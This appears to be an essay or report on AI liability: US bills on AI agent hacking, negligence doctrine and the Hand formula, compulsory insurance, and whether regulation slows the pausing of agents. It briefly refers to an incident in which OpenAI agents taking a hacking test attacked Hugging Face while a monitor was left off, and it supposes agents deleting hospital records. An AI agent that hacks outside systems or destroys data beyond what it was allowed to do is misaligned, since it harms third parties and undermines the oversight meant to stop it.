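In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and the government published an action plan for international cooperation on AI. But supporting a new organisation is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. Members of the US Congress want to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, which may lead Chinese officials to see any limit on AI as an attempt to keep their country behind. Governments could more easily start by exchanging warnings about incidents, which does not require inspections.

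### Liability as a control loop

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe. In control terms, liability is a feedback loop in which someone who is harmed sues and wins damages, and the company changes its conduct to avoid paying again. The threat of damages can also make companies more careful before any harm occurs. Courts can provide further feedback by making a company hand over records it would not otherwise publish.

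A negligence claim in American courts generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith, 2026, *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*). If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI's failure to switch on the monitor would be good evidence of a missing precaution. But Hugging Face contained the attack, so its damages might be small. Liability depends on the size of the loss, while system safety also covers the hazard, which may have been much greater.

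Delay weakens the loop further. If an agent erased a hospital's records in March 2027, the hospital might sue that autumn, go to trial in 2029 and win the final appeal in 2031. By then, the developer would probably have retired the model and might have replaced the team that built it.

Responsibility for harm is also hard to assign when many parties contributed to it. In a chain of agents from three suppliers, the suppliers and the buyer can all blame one another. Contracts may decide who pays. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes a major AI provider's terms that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Someone who never signed those terms can usually still sue the provider, but the terms may leave the customer to bear its own losses, even though it cannot change how the provider trains its model.

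Some losses would also be larger than any company could pay. Suppose that a developer worth $50 billion could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a safeguard costing $200 million a year would lower the yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points. The yearly benefit would be:

- for society: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion
- for the company: 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million.

The safeguard's benefit to society is five times its cost, but its benefit to the company is only a quarter of its cost, because the company cannot lose more than it has.

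Compulsory insurance could reduce this gap. One proposal from the panel that Keith describes draws on the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear accident law that requires operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than their insurance covers. An insurer can inspect a company and raise its premium after finding a weakness, which gives managers feedback before an accident. A shared fund would also give developers a reason to care about one another's safety. But insurers have few past AI accidents to use in setting premiums, and the nuclear law caps what the industry pays, so a similar cap for AI would leave the largest losses uncovered.

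### How voluntary standards become evidence

Companies' voluntary promises can affect negligence cases even without a new law. When a court asks what a reasonable developer would have done, it can look at published safety frameworks, technical standards and the White House accord. A claimant could use the accord, for example, to argue that the industry already accepts the need to check its internal controls.

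This could encourage companies to agree on low standards, but American courts do not have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Tug owners did not generally provide radios at the time. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. He later suggested comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, and its size, L. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if:

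B < P × L

The $200 million safeguard in the example above would easily meet this test because it prevents $1 billion in expected losses. A court could therefore find the developer negligent for leaving it out, but the victims still could not recover more than the company had.

### What two liability bills would change

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would extend the main federal anti-hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if they did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

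The phrase "reason to know" is useful because a company could not escape liability merely by avoiding tests of its agents. In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so the company knew what they might do. A court would mainly have to decide whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to block an operator or developer that commits or attempts a hacking offence, which could change its conduct before anyone wins damages.

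The bill covers only hacking, so it might not apply to an agent that has permission to edit hospital records and deletes them by mistake. Its criminal penalties could also discourage staff from writing down their concerns. Keith's panellists warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. Hawley may struggle to persuade his own party. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his call for regulation as at odds with much of the party and the White House.

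*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation. Third parties could include a company attacked by someone else's agent, or a patient whose hospital uses an agent. They would still need evidence such as logs, which the developer usually holds. Requiring developers to prove they had taken reasonable care would help these claimants more than only confirming their right to sue.

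Another approach is to treat an AI system as a product. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would do this, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley. This would suit component faults, because product claims usually concern a defect. It would be harder to apply when a system failed even though each product in it worked as specified, unless the claimant could show that the maker should have designed for that combination of products.

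These bills could work alongside the FRONTIER Act. The July text preserves generally applicable state laws, so ordinary negligence claims against developers should survive even if the state frontier laws do not.

### Whether more regulation can reduce control

More regulators, insurers and lawsuits would also mean more procedures inside the company. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that regulation can make an organisation look better governed while leaving it with less control over its AI. Authority spreads across the legal, compliance, security and technical departments. New committees can advise but not decide. Outside suppliers control the technology, and procedures slow down anyone who needs to intervene.

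Suppose an engineer can pause an agent in 10 minutes. After a new law, the company also requires three departments to approve each pause, one after another, and each approval takes 40 minutes. A pause now takes 130 minutes, even though the company has more records and may get a better audit report.

Frimpong presents this as a hypothesis to guide research, and neither tests it nor claims that it applies everywhere. The July incident gives it little support, because authority at OpenAI was fragmented even though the company faced few rules about internal tests. The hypothesis may fit hospitals and banks better, because they are responsible for AI systems that their suppliers control.

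Researchers could test Frimpong's claim by timing how long developers take to pause an agent in surprise drills, before and after the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Slower pauses after the audits begin would support the claim, though other changes at the companies could also explain them. Regulators can already reduce the danger by requiring extra approvals to restart an agent but not to pause one.
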